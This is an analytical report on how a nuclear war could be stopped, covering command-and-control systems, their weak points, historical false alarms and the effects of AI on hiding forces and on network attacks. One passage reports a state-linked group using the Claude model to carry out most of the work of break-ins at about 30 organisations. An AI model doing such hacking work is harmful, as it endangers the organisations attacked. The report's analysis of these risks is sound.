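# Ending a nuclear war: command and control, and the role of advanced AI

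## What has to happen for a nuclear war to stop

Nuclear war termination means stopping a war after nuclear weapons have exploded, by ceasefire, settlement or surrender, before the two sides have spent their arsenals. It is a small subject in strategic studies. Most writing on nuclear weapons concerns deterrence, the effort to keep an enemy from attacking by persuading it that it would lose more than it gained. In *On Nuclear War*, the political scientist Stephen Cimbala (2012) describes nuclear war as a failure of deterrence that could still get worse, because the sides could keep firing until they ran out of weapons or of major cities to hit.

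History offers almost no guidance on how to stop a nuclear war. The only one so far ended in 1945 with the surrender of Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have never used these weapons against each other. The literature therefore relies on reasoning, wargames and what governments have published about their command systems.

Ending a war also differs from winning it. Ending it only requires the firing to stop at a point both governments can accept, whoever is ahead. But planners tend to treat the two as the same. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) built two tabletop exercises on the premise that China uses a few nuclear weapons to end a war on terms it likes. *JP 3-72* (2020), the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on nuclear operations, lists getting a better peace as one possible reason for an enemy to use nuclear weapons. In plans like these, a side expects one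 more successful strike to end the war on its terms, so if both sides hold such a plan, the war goes on.

Intra-war deterrence is the use of threats and restraint to discourage an enemy from escalating a war that has already begun, meaning from increasing its intensity or scope. It can hold off escalation and so allow more time to end the war, but it doesn't settle the conflict by itself.

### A question from the 1980s

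American scholars took up the problem in the last decade of the Cold War. Cimbala edited a volume called *Strategic War Termination* in 1986, and the same year George Quester wrote on how the choice of targets affects the chance of stopping a war. Paul Davis, a defence analyst, contributed a chapter on modelling deterrence, escalation control and war termination to the 1986 book *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so work linking AI to this question dates back forty years. *Managing Nuclear Operations* (Carter, Steinbruner and Zraket 1987) drew on people with experience of the command system and covered ways to end a nuclear war short of an all-out exchange.

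They reached no settled answer. Cimbala blames the size of the arsenals, the direction of military thinking in both countries, and a policy debate split between people who thought the weapons existed only to deter and people who planned to use them. Little attention went to how a government might keep a nuclear war under political control. Much of the technical work of the time instead examined whether the United States could still retaliate after a Soviet first strike. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recalls that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s was that it could. After the Cold War, he writes, investment dried up and the command equipment went out of date.

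Cimbala argued in 2012 for reopening the question of how to end a nuclear war because the danger had changed. It now depended more on who held the weapons and what they wanted them for than on how many there were. A war between India and Pakistan, for example, could be terrible and still leave a great deal to save, and it could draw in other nuclear powers. He expected resistance from people who think that planning for deterrence to fail weakens it.

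Interest in intra-war deterrence has since returned among American decision-makers, according to CSIS's *Project Atom 2024* (2024). But the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), a workshop report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that Western ideas of how to prevail rely heavily on escalation, without a clear account of how to manage it. When participants played through a conflict, the Western side's only shared framework for choosing a course of action was an American deterrence concept from 2006.

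### States A and B

Suppose states A and B are fighting a regional war, and each has used two nuclear weapons. So far this is a limited nuclear war, meaning that the weapons used are few or confined to certain targets or regions. Each state has 20 launch units left. A launch unit is a crew and the nuclear weapons it can fire from a truck, an aircraft or a submarine. A's leader doesn't know the true number of units B has left, and may believe it is 12, or 30.

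### The conditions for stopping

For the firing to stop and stay stopped, six things have to hold on both sides at roughly the same time.

1. Leaders are alive and in control of their forces. Cimbala treats this as a prerequisite for any negotiation. An attack meant to kill the leaders or cut them off, known as decapitation, works directly against it.
2. They know roughly what has happened: what exploded, who fired it, what each side has left. Even in a small nuclear war, Cimbala warns, leaders may have no reliable information about the enemy's forces or its chain of command.
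3. They can reach each other, and each has reason to believe that the person on the line speaks for the other government.
4. Each prefers stopping to continuing. Surviving weapons cut both ways here. A reserve that is safe from attack lets a government bargain for a peace instead of accepting one. A reserve that looks vulnerable tempts it to fire first, on the logic of "use them or lose them". Public demands for revenge push the same way.
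5. Their forces obey. A unit that has lost contact may have instructions to keep fighting until it hears otherwise. A commander who has watched his country burn may hear the order perfectly well and refuse it.
6. Each side can tell whether the other is complying. Cimbala's essay leaves the monitoring of ceasefires aside, along with bargaining, but a ceasefire that nobody can check may not outlast the first rumour.

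A failure in one place spreads to the others. Suppose both leaders have agreed to stop, but one of A's crews misses the message and fires. B's leader wanted to stop an hour ago, but now can't tell whether the crew disobeyed orders or A's agreement was a trick. B's leader no longer wants to stop, and fires back. A's leader, who ordered the halt in good faith, then concludes that B never meant to keep the agreement.

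A halt order may not stop every launch unit, even when each unit is highly reliable. If each of the 40 units has a 99 percent chance of receiving and obeying the order, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 do so is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 percent. At 95 percent per unit, it drops to about 13 percent. In practice, units share radio links and commanders, so their failures would cluster. This makes a complete halt more likely than the calculation suggests, but it also means that more units could miss the order at once. A unit that misses the order doesn't necessarily fire. That depends on its standing instructions, and in particular on pre-delegation, the authority a government may have given commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Contact between the leaders also matters, because a government that can explain a stray launch within minutes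 has some chance of preserving the ceasefire.

### The machinery of command

Several of these conditions depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of attacks and send orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the United States alone has 250 separate NC3 systems. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020), in *NC3*, give the five functions that the Pentagon listed in 2018. American publications describe at length how each function supports a strike. The last column below, on what each would have to do for a halt, is mostly inference.

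| Function | For a strike | For a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detect launches and judge whether an attack is under way | Confirm that launches have ceased, and tell a stray shot from a new attack |
| Planning | Prepare strike options | Work out which units stand down, when, and in what order |
| Conferencing | Connect the leader with military advisers | Connect the leader with advisers who also know what the enemy has offered |
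| Orders | Receive the leader's decision and send it out | Send a cancellation to every unit, including those out of contact |
| Direction of forces | Have crews authenticate the order and launch | Have crews authenticate the order, hold fire and make weapons safe |

The American launch procedure is unusually well documented, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes it in detail. Infrared satellites detect the heat of missile engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radars can independently detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Meanwhile, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people, up to the president if the warning holds. The president may wait or may order a launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land. Once the president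 wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The prepared options are in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide always keeps near the president.

According to Brookings (2020), the president then gives identity codes from a card known as the "biscuit", and the defence secretary or another official generally verifies that the order is genuine. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message for missile launch centres, submarines and bombers. The crews check that the message is authentic and carry out the order.

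A halt order would take the same route in worse conditions. It could not recall a missile in flight, though it might reach a bomber. According to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, planners expect nuclear effects to disrupt some communications for minutes and perhaps hours. Command aircraft and hardened links are meant to keep working through the disruption. Even so, if A's leader decided at noon to stop, some crews might still not know at two.

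On paper, American command arrangements provide for stopping a nuclear war. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019) defines force direction as carrying out decisions on the "execution, termination, destruction, and disablement of nuclear weapons". The Joint Chiefs use nearly the same words and include a "return to stability" among nuclear operations. Stopping already required a separate order in 1945. The directive of that July, which Knight-Boyle reproduces, told the air force to drop further atomic bombs as soon as they were ready, and it took an order from President Truman to stop them.

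Still, the definition does not set out a procedure. The Joint Chiefs' manual has chapters on targeting, command and weapon safety, but none on termination. Classified plans may go further. Other nuclear states disclose much less. Cimbala notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea keep secret how they have divided custody of their weapons and the authority to fire them. "Termination" also refers only to a state's own nuclear operations, so A can halt all 20 of its units and still be at war with B. The five functions do not include talking to the enemy.

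### The kinds of AI at issue

"AI in nuclear command" covers several technologies that would affect a ceasefire in different ways. The most familiar is pattern recognition, in which models pick out objects or events in images and sensor data. It could help A's leader learn what exploded and where, but it could also find B's mobile launchers and submarines. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, considers this second use especially destabilising in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, because a state that doubts its reserve will survive has more reason to strike early. Shanahan was writing about deterrence broadly, but the point applies even more strongly once a war has started.

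Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions, write, and act as advisers or agents. They are most likely to be used in decision support, which is software that summarises information, forecasts or proposes options while a person makes the decision. Shanahan worries most about their use outside the formal nuclear system. For example, an intelligence analyst could draft a summary with an LLM, and that summary could go into an assessment and then a briefing without the leader ever learning that a model was involved.

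AI agents take actions across computer systems, sometimes without supervision. An agent might get a halt order through by rerouting messages around a destroyed relay. But Shanahan thinks it is much easier to direct an agent towards a task than to enforce a list of things it must never do.

As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or its formal decision procedures. But he also quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping the authority. These statements are consistent only if helping with a decision doesn't count as part of the procedure, and that distinction would be hard to draw in a crisis. The American commitment to human control over nuclear use does at least cover decisions to stop. The Congressional Research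 Service notes that in 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

An automated retaliation system launches weapons, or releases the authority to launch them, under preset conditions without a new decision by the national leader. It needs only a few sensors and a simple rule, not machine learning. If the rule is to fire when contact with the capital is lost, the system cannot distinguish a broken radio link from a dead government, and a leader who wants a ceasefire has to get through in time to switch it off.

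## Keeping a leader able to give orders

A government can stop a war only if someone with the authority to decide is alive and reachable. Military planners have worked on this problem since the 1950s, usually to ensure that they could retaliate. An enemy that killed the leader or cut communications in the first minutes might escape retaliation, so the command system had to survive the attack for at least long enough to send one message. Agreeing on a ceasefire takes longer than sending one message, possibly days.

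*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two demands on the system. Crews must always be able to carry out an authorised order (positive control), and nobody must be able to use a weapon without one (negative control). A halt order needs both, because it has to get through and nobody may fire after that.

### The American system

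If an American president dies, the vice president takes over. Next in line are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then cabinet members in a fixed order. During events such as the State of the Union address, one cabinet member stays away from the Capitol so that a single strike can't kill everyone in line.

The Pentagon's command centre, which dates from the 1960s, handles nuclear operations day to day. Its backups include bunkers inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania and Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Potential enemies have known the locations of all three for decades. Mobile command posts on the ground would be one way to address this, but Hays notes that very little about them is public.

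The better-known answer is to put the command post in an aircraft. The Air Force has four E-4Bs and the Navy has 16 E-6Bs, according to *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed* (Trevithick, 2026). The E-4B is a Boeing 747 equipped to carry the president or the defence secretary during a nuclear war. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and serves as a backup command post for bombers and land-based missiles. Its crew can launch Minuteman missiles from the air if the bunkers in the missile fields are out of action.

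From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, in a mission called Looking Glass. The E-6B has since taken over the mission, with a battle staff of about 20. Hays writes that the general or admiral aboard may direct nuclear operations under classified rules once the ground centres have failed. That officer could keep the forces under command and still be unable to end the war. The rules delegate military authority, but the power to make an agreement with a foreign government belongs to the president, and nothing public suggests that it would pass to the officer.

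Hersman and colleagues explain that planners call the everyday network the "thick line" and the part meant to survive an attack the "thin line". The thin line connects the president, the defence secretary and the senior commanders. It carries far less than the thick line, and a leader who falls back on it loses much of the staff and information needed to negotiate.

Orders travel to the forces by several routes at once. Bombers receive them by satellite and high-frequency radio, and missile crews also have buried cables. Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequencies penetrate the top few metres, so the Navy broadcasts on them from shore stations and from the E-6B aircraft, which trails an antenna about five miles long. A submarine can't reply on these frequencies because it couldn't carry the transmitter. It can reply by satellite, at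 some risk of giving away its position. The difficulty of replying hardly matters for a launch order, but after a halt order the leader would badly want to know that the submarine had received it.

### What other nuclear states have disclosed

Russia's arrangements look broadly like the American ones. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a nuclear briefcase, called a Cheget. Russia also has deep bunkers, Il-80 flying command posts converted from Il-86 airliners, and a very powerful low-frequency transmitter on the Kola Peninsula for sending messages to submarines. It has a backup system, Perimeter, for passing launch orders if contact with the leadership is lost.

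In China, authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party leader chairs. For decades China kept its warheads in storage, away from its missiles, so a launch order would have set off days of visible movement. The Pentagon believes this is changing and that China wants to be able to fire on warning, which would leave its leader less time to cancel a launch order.

India announced its nuclear command structure in January 2003. A Political Council under the prime minister authorises nuclear use, and an Executive Council under the national security adviser carries out its decisions. The government said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities" but did not name anyone in them, so an enemy would have to guess who was entitled to accept a ceasefire.

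Pakistan's National Command Authority is also headed by the prime minister, and a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, serves as its secretariat. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a separate commander for the strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. Civilians formally make the decisions, but the army has such a hold on the command system that a ceasefire order might not reach the launchers without its consent. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system, so an attempt to remove him could eliminate the only person able to call off the war.

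### How command breaks down

A bunker can survive the blast and heat of a nuclear explosion if it is deep enough and the weapon lands far enough away. Cheyenne Mountain can withstand a great deal of pressure, but Hays points out that depth gives less protection against newer earth-penetrating weapons. American command sites also cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one disaster could damage several.

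A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that can burn out electronics over a very wide area. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Street lights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and over the following months the radiation left in orbit disabled several satellites. Command aircraft and some military satellites are protected against these effects, but most of the civilian equipment around them is not.

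Satellites carry warnings and orders, and the United States has relied on a few large ones. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called such satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". Russia and China have worked on ways to destroy or disable them, and jamming can block a satellite's signals without damaging it. Gebara (2026), who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, listed enemy advances in space, cyber and conventional strike weapons among the reasons to replace the command system.

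An enemy might damage nuclear command without meaning to. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which carry nuclear orders, are used mostly for ordinary military traffic, according to Hays. That traffic alone would make them worth attacking in a conventional war. If State B jammed one to slow State A's tanks, A's leader would see a nuclear link fail and could reasonably suspect the start of a decapitation attack. Hersman and colleagues doubt that the United States will be able to separate nuclear from ordinary traffic in its new system.

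A loss of electrical power could outlast the other problems. Bunkers have generators, but these need fuel, parts and people to run them. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, warned that critical missions at American bases depended on a civilian electricity grid that might be down for a long time. Even routine faults can cut crews off from their weapons. In October 2010 launch crews at a Wyoming base lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour because of a badly seated circuit card.

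Confusion over who is in charge can arise even when no equipment is damaged. After a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, the vice president was on an aircraft, and the FBI took Reagan's authentication card along with his clothes. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters "I am in control here", though three people were ahead of him in the line of succession. The 9/11 Commission reported that on 11 September 2001, President Bush's line to the White House shelter kept dropping, and for a time he couldn't reach his defence secretary. Neither day involved a nuclear weapon or an enemy trying to disrupt communications.

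In a nuclear war, somebody would probably try to confuse people about who speaks for the government. Hersman and colleagues worry that forged videos and flooded news channels could do this, and they call such confusion potentially devastating even when the senior officials themselves have no doubts. In a ceasefire, the enemy also needs to know who speaks for the government, a problem they don't discuss at length. If A's president is dead and two officials each announce a different policy, B has no good way to know which of them the launch crews will obey.

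### Ball, Blair and the limits of control

By 1980 the American government wanted a command system that could run a long nuclear war. President Carter's directive PD-59 called for flexible targeting, lasting command links and leaders who could survive, and a Reagan directive soon afterwards made similar demands. Carter's staff had some idea of how far the system fell short, because his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had ordered unannounced evacuation drills at the White House that exposed serious weaknesses in getting the president out.

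In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball estimated that 50 to 100 warheads would be enough to destroy the fixed sites of the American national command system or badly impair its links with the forces. That was around one percent of the long-range warheads the Soviet Union then had. He argued that control would be very hard to keep after several tens of strategic weapons had exploded, even if both sides took care to spare each other's command. He thought more spending wouldn't change this much, because command systems are by nature more fragile than the weapons they control.

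In *Foreign Policy* the same year, John Steinbruner wrote that as few as 50 weapons could probably end the government's ability to direct its forces coherently. He still expected retaliation. Individual submarine, bomber and missile crews might fire on their own judgement or old instructions, with nobody coordinating them. That prospect could be enough to deter a first strike, but it would also make a ceasefire very hard to arrange.

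In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, studied the American command system from the 1960s to the 1980s. He argued that weapons that survive a first strike are of little use to a government that can't direct them, so the usual way of comparing the superpowers, by counting the warheads each would have left, could mislead badly. Weak command also pushed leaders towards launch on warning, since they might be unable to organise a reply later. Blair wanted money for command ahead of new weapons. He also proposed a policy of "no immediate second use", under which the United States would absorb an attack and delay its response while its leaders worked out what had happened.

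Davis recalls that the best assessments of the mid-1980s expected the United States to be able to retaliate. That doesn't contradict any of this, because getting one order out to enough of the surviving forces is much easier than controlling them for a week.

Ball's "several tens" is a judgement about a war between superpowers, and nobody has been able to test it. States A and B have used four weapons between them, well short of his range. If each fired ten more, the total would be 24, which is close to it. A smaller state may also reach its limit sooner, because it has fewer bunkers, cables and trained staff to lose. If Ball was roughly right, A and B have to start bargaining early, while both still have a working command system.

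### Rebuilding the American system

The United States is now replacing most of this equipment. The Congressional Budget Office, CBO (2025), estimates that command, communications and early warning will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, with about $79 billion for modernisation and the rest for running the systems. Of the total, $78 billion is for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. Early warning, which takes about half the money, helps a leader check that the firing has stopped, but it does not help get the order to stop to a submarine.

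These figures assume that every programme stays on budget, which the audits make hard to believe. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that large American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable.

| Job | In service now | Replacement | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link to submarines | 16 E-6B aircraft | E-130J, a converted transport plane | Production decision about a year late, now due in April 2029 |
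| Airborne backup for bombers and missile crews | The same 16 E-6Bs | Looking Glass-Next | Very early stages |
| Flying command post for national leaders | Four E-4Bs | E-4C | Air Force signed a $13 billion contract in 2024 |
| Missile-warning satellites | Space-Based Infrared System | Next-generation infrared satellites | Main payload about $340 million over budget; in July 2026 the first launch was due no earlier than October |
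| Protected satellite communications | AEHF | Evolved Strategic Satcom | $2.8 billion contract in 2025 for the first two satellites; service due in the 2030s |
| Land-based missiles, with their silos and command bunkers | Minuteman III | Sentinel | At least $141 billion for the whole programme; first flight about four years late, in March 2028 |
| Ground control of GPS satellites | Existing control system | OCX | Space Force cancelled it in April 2026 and will upgrade the old system |

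The delay in replacing the E-6B, the aircraft that relays orders to submarines, bears most directly on a ceasefire. The E-6B is a version of the Boeing 707, which went out of production in 1991, and the Navy finds the fleet harder to keep flying each year. GAO reports that contractors are now trying to make the radio equipment light enough for the replacement's smaller airframe. An independent review predicted this problem in September 2024. The Navy's programme office told GAO that the programme remained on track but provided no documents to support this.

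Trevithick also points out that the E-130J will communicate only with submarines, so the Air Force needs a separate aircraft for the Looking Glass mission before the last E-6B retires. It has barely begun work on one. The E-130J has one advantage in a long war, which is that it can use short, rough runways that the E-6B can't. This gives the crew more places to land and refuel after the main bases are destroyed. But the E-130J is slower and flies lower than the E-6B.

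GAO counts more than 600 Minuteman facilities across five states, including silos and command bunkers, all of which need replacing. Military Times (2026) reported in February that the Air Force and its contractor had still not settled the design of Sentinel's software or a schedule for delivering it. Until Sentinel arrives, crews will keep using the old bunkers and cables.

The GPS cancellation matters here because GPS satellites also carry most of the American sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The control system had cost billions, and the Space Force had formally accepted it before tests with the rest of the GPS network found too many faults. Programmes like this suggest that the command system in the early 2030s will combine new digital parts with equipment well past its planned life.

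### AI and the ability to hide

Command aircraft, mobile missiles and submarines are safe because an enemy doesn't know where they are. AI threatens that secrecy by making searches easier. A satellite network can produce far more images than analysts can look at, but a model can check every one and compare the results with radar and intercepted signals. Hays expects AI to combine data from American and allied radars and satellites into a single picture for missile defence. We can fairly safely infer that the same methods would help a state look for launchers on the ground.

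The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and computing were already reducing the safety states had gained by hiding their weapons. Edward Geist argues nearly the opposite in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He says AI also helps the side that hides, because it can design decoys and false signals aimed at the enemy's models.

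A good model may still not be good enough, because most of the vehicles it flags may not be launchers. Suppose all 20 of B's launch units are on trucks, and A uses a model to examine 50,000 truck-sized objects. The model recognises 90 percent of real launchers and wrongly flags one ordinary truck in a thousand. It will flag about 18 launchers and 50 harmless vehicles, so only about one flag in four will be right. Repeated looks from different sensors would remove many of the mistakes, but good decoys would reintroduce some, because a decoy can fool every sensor in the same way.

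But B's leader doesn't see this calculation, and knows only that A has bought a lot of AI and may have found most of the launchers. That fear can make B disperse its units more widely and hide them by switching off their radios, which makes a later halt order harder to deliver. A's model could therefore make a ceasefire less likely even if it doesn't work.

Submarines are probably safer than trucks. The sea is large and noisy, and there are no photographs to search. AI can pick faint patterns out of sonar data, but it needs sensors in the right place to collect that data. A state with one or two boats at sea and a narrow route out of port is at greater risk than the United States.

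Leaders are easier to find than submarines because other people travel with them. In June 2025 Israel bombed a bunker in Tehran where Iran's security council was meeting, and the *New York Times* later reported that Israel had located the meeting through the guards' phones. The council members survived. An operation like that doesn't require AI, but AI is good at sorting huge numbers of phone and camera records. The obvious precaution is for leaders to stay apart and use their phones and radios less, but this also makes them slower to answer an offer to end the war.

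### AI and attacks on the network

Evidence about AI and hacking comes almost entirely from civilian systems. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the flaws in a set of software and placed in the top 5 percent of more than 400 mostly human teams. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, and the model's reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Models have since become much better at this kind of task.

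Defenders have the same tools. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

There is no public evidence that an AI system has broken into nuclear command anywhere, so what follows about nuclear systems is inference. Old equipment gives some protection because much of it predates the internet and has few connections to other systems. Hays thinks the risk is concentrated where old parts meet new digital ones, and modernisation is creating more of these connections every year. Audits of the new parts have had mixed results. Pentagon test officials rated the GPS control system a high cybersecurity risk before it was cancelled. The new missile-warning satellite went through four rounds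 of cyber testing in 2025, and its programme office reported no significant findings.

AI may favour the attacker more in nuclear command than it does elsewhere, because flaws there can take longer to repair. A software company can repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Nuclear command equipment must be formally certified to do exactly what it should, even under attack, and a change may require further tests. There are good reasons for this caution, but if AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws equally fast, attackers could exploit a flaw before defenders can repair it. The practical answer is to search for flaws in peacetime and have the repairs certified before a crisis.

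During a war, a suspected intrusion could do as much harm as a real one. If A's link to a missile base fails, the cause might be a power cut, a burnt-out circuit or B's hackers, and A may need days to find out which. A might also stop trusting a working link. A crew that believes an enemy could forge its orders has a reason to ignore a genuine order to halt.

### One order or several days of talking

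American requirements for nuclear command and control were developed for a case in which missiles are on their way and the president has minutes to decide. Hersman and colleagues write that future crises could run for days, weeks or months, much of it in public. A system built to send one launch order may not keep working through a crisis that long.

The worry is worth taking seriously because a ceasefire might need many more messages than a launch order, and each one could fail to arrive. Suppose A's leader has moved to a backup bunker, where the radio link to the forces has a 50 percent chance of working in any given hour. A launch order that can wait four hours has a 1 − 0.5⁴ chance of getting through, or about 94 percent. A ceasefire might need ten messages in a row, as A stands some units down, corrects mistakes and passes on new deadlines. If each has to arrive within four hours, the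 chance that all ten do so over the same link is (1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰, or about 52 percent.

Extending the deadline to eight hours for each message raises the chance of getting all ten through to about 96 percent. But the exchange could then last more than three days, and the equipment has to keep working for that long. If fuel and spare parts run low and the chance of getting a message through in any given hour falls to 25 percent, the chance of getting all ten through drops to about 35 percent. A single launch order would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through within eight hours. The calculation treats each hour as independent, which is too simple, since a link that has just failed is likely to stay down for a while.

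Aircraft have the same difficulty. The Air Force says the E-4B can fly for 12 hours without refuelling. Tankers can extend that, but they need bases of their own, and engines wear and crews tire however much fuel is available. Four aircraft can easily keep a president aloft through the first night, but keeping one in the air for two weeks without a proper maintenance base would be much harder.

The worry can also be overstated. Washington has asked for lasting command links since PD-59, even if speed usually came first in its plans. Radio conditions recover after a nuclear explosion, often within hours, and engineers can repair cables and find other routes if the bombing has stopped. Diplomats don't need the launch network and can use any working telephone.

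The size of the war matters most. The argument is weak if a large country has suffered two explosions on its territory, because it would still have nearly all of its command system. After 50 explosions, the country might have very little of that system left. A small state with one bunker and a handful of trained staff could lose as much from a single well-placed hit, so the enemy's decision not to attack that bunker may help a ceasefire more than anything the state can build.

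Some of the remedies are cheap compared with new satellites. A government can store fuel for weeks instead of days and train relief crews. It can also settle in law who may accept a ceasefire if the leader is dead, and give that person's staff the means to prove this authority to the launch crews. The American programmes in the table above pay for aircraft, satellites and bunkers, but none of them settles who would hold that authority.

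## Finding out what has happened

A leader who has survived the first explosions and can still communicate with their forces most needs to find out who fired, what the weapons hit, how much damage they did, whether more are on the way, and whether the enemy's leader ordered the attack.

Within minutes, computers can trace a missile's track back to the launch site, which usually identifies the country, and forward to the area where the warhead will land. Aircraft, cruise missiles and submarines leave less evidence, and analysing fallout in a laboratory takes days at best. The explosion detectors on GPS satellites would help, but Hays warns that the Pentagon has been slow to modernise them and that they could become a weak link.

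Damage is harder to judge. Smoke and dust hide the ground from ordinary cameras, though not from imaging radar. If nobody in a city can be reached by phone, the city may have been destroyed or may only have lost power.

No sensor can show who gave the order, so A has to rely on indirect evidence to tell a stray shot from a broken promise. One missile from an area where bombing has cut the cables looks more like a stray shot than ten missiles fired together would.

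### From a heat signal to a conference call

The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the American system compares each heat source its satellites detect with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the air and on the ground can look similar, so a system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also pick up many things that aren't missiles.

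Radars then look for a solid object in flight. They rely on different physics from the satellites, so a glint of sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite shouldn't cause one on a radar. American officers call this double check "dual phenomenology", and it is a basic requirement of the system.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the first American warning satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice and the older northern radars about 15. For missiles from submarines near the coast, notice could be as short as three minutes.

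Officers assess the data in conference calls at three levels. The first is a missile display conference among duty officers at the command posts. If a threat looks possible, people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs join a threat assessment conference, and commanders start protecting their forces. The president joins at the third level, the missile attack conference.

Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980. Another 147, about two a week, were held on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents were escalated to a threat assessment, and none was an attack. One involved real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched from the Kuril Islands in March 1980 for training. Notes in the National Security Archive record that the projected track of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.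 The conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that both missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

States A and B would have less information and less time. Few countries have missile-warning satellites, and a missile fired between neighbours might land in eight minutes, when A's officers could still be on their first call.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command in Colorado that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that earlier false warnings had been less convincing. This one looked exactly like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile fields because a test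 scenario had entered the live system.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) sent the White House an explanation of the alarm by the defence secretary, Harold Brown. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had direct feeds from the sensors as well as this display, and within a minute they noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

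A 46-cent chip caused the next failure. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any launches. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines.

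The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to President Carter, traces the false missile counts minute by minute. Six minutes in, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers doubted these reports: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that a real attack would, and each command post had a different picture. It still took 32 minutes to end the threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off before then.

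Three days later the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC took 17 minutes to end the alert.

One of these alarms also woke Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at about three in the morning. By Robert Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant called to report 250 missiles, then 2,200, and called a third time to say other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had been about a minute from phoning the president. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to June 1980, which fits the hour the June alarm began.

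Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a war, because people had caught the machine's mistake. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, is less reassured. The operators could see that the sensors showed no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists assumed that an attack could come at any minute. Podvig finds no good reason for the threat assessment conference on 3 June. Both readings fit the record. Nobody prepared to launch a missile, but it took half an hour to dismiss a warning that nobody believed. In a war, the enemy might see the bombers' engines running and conclude that they were about to attack.

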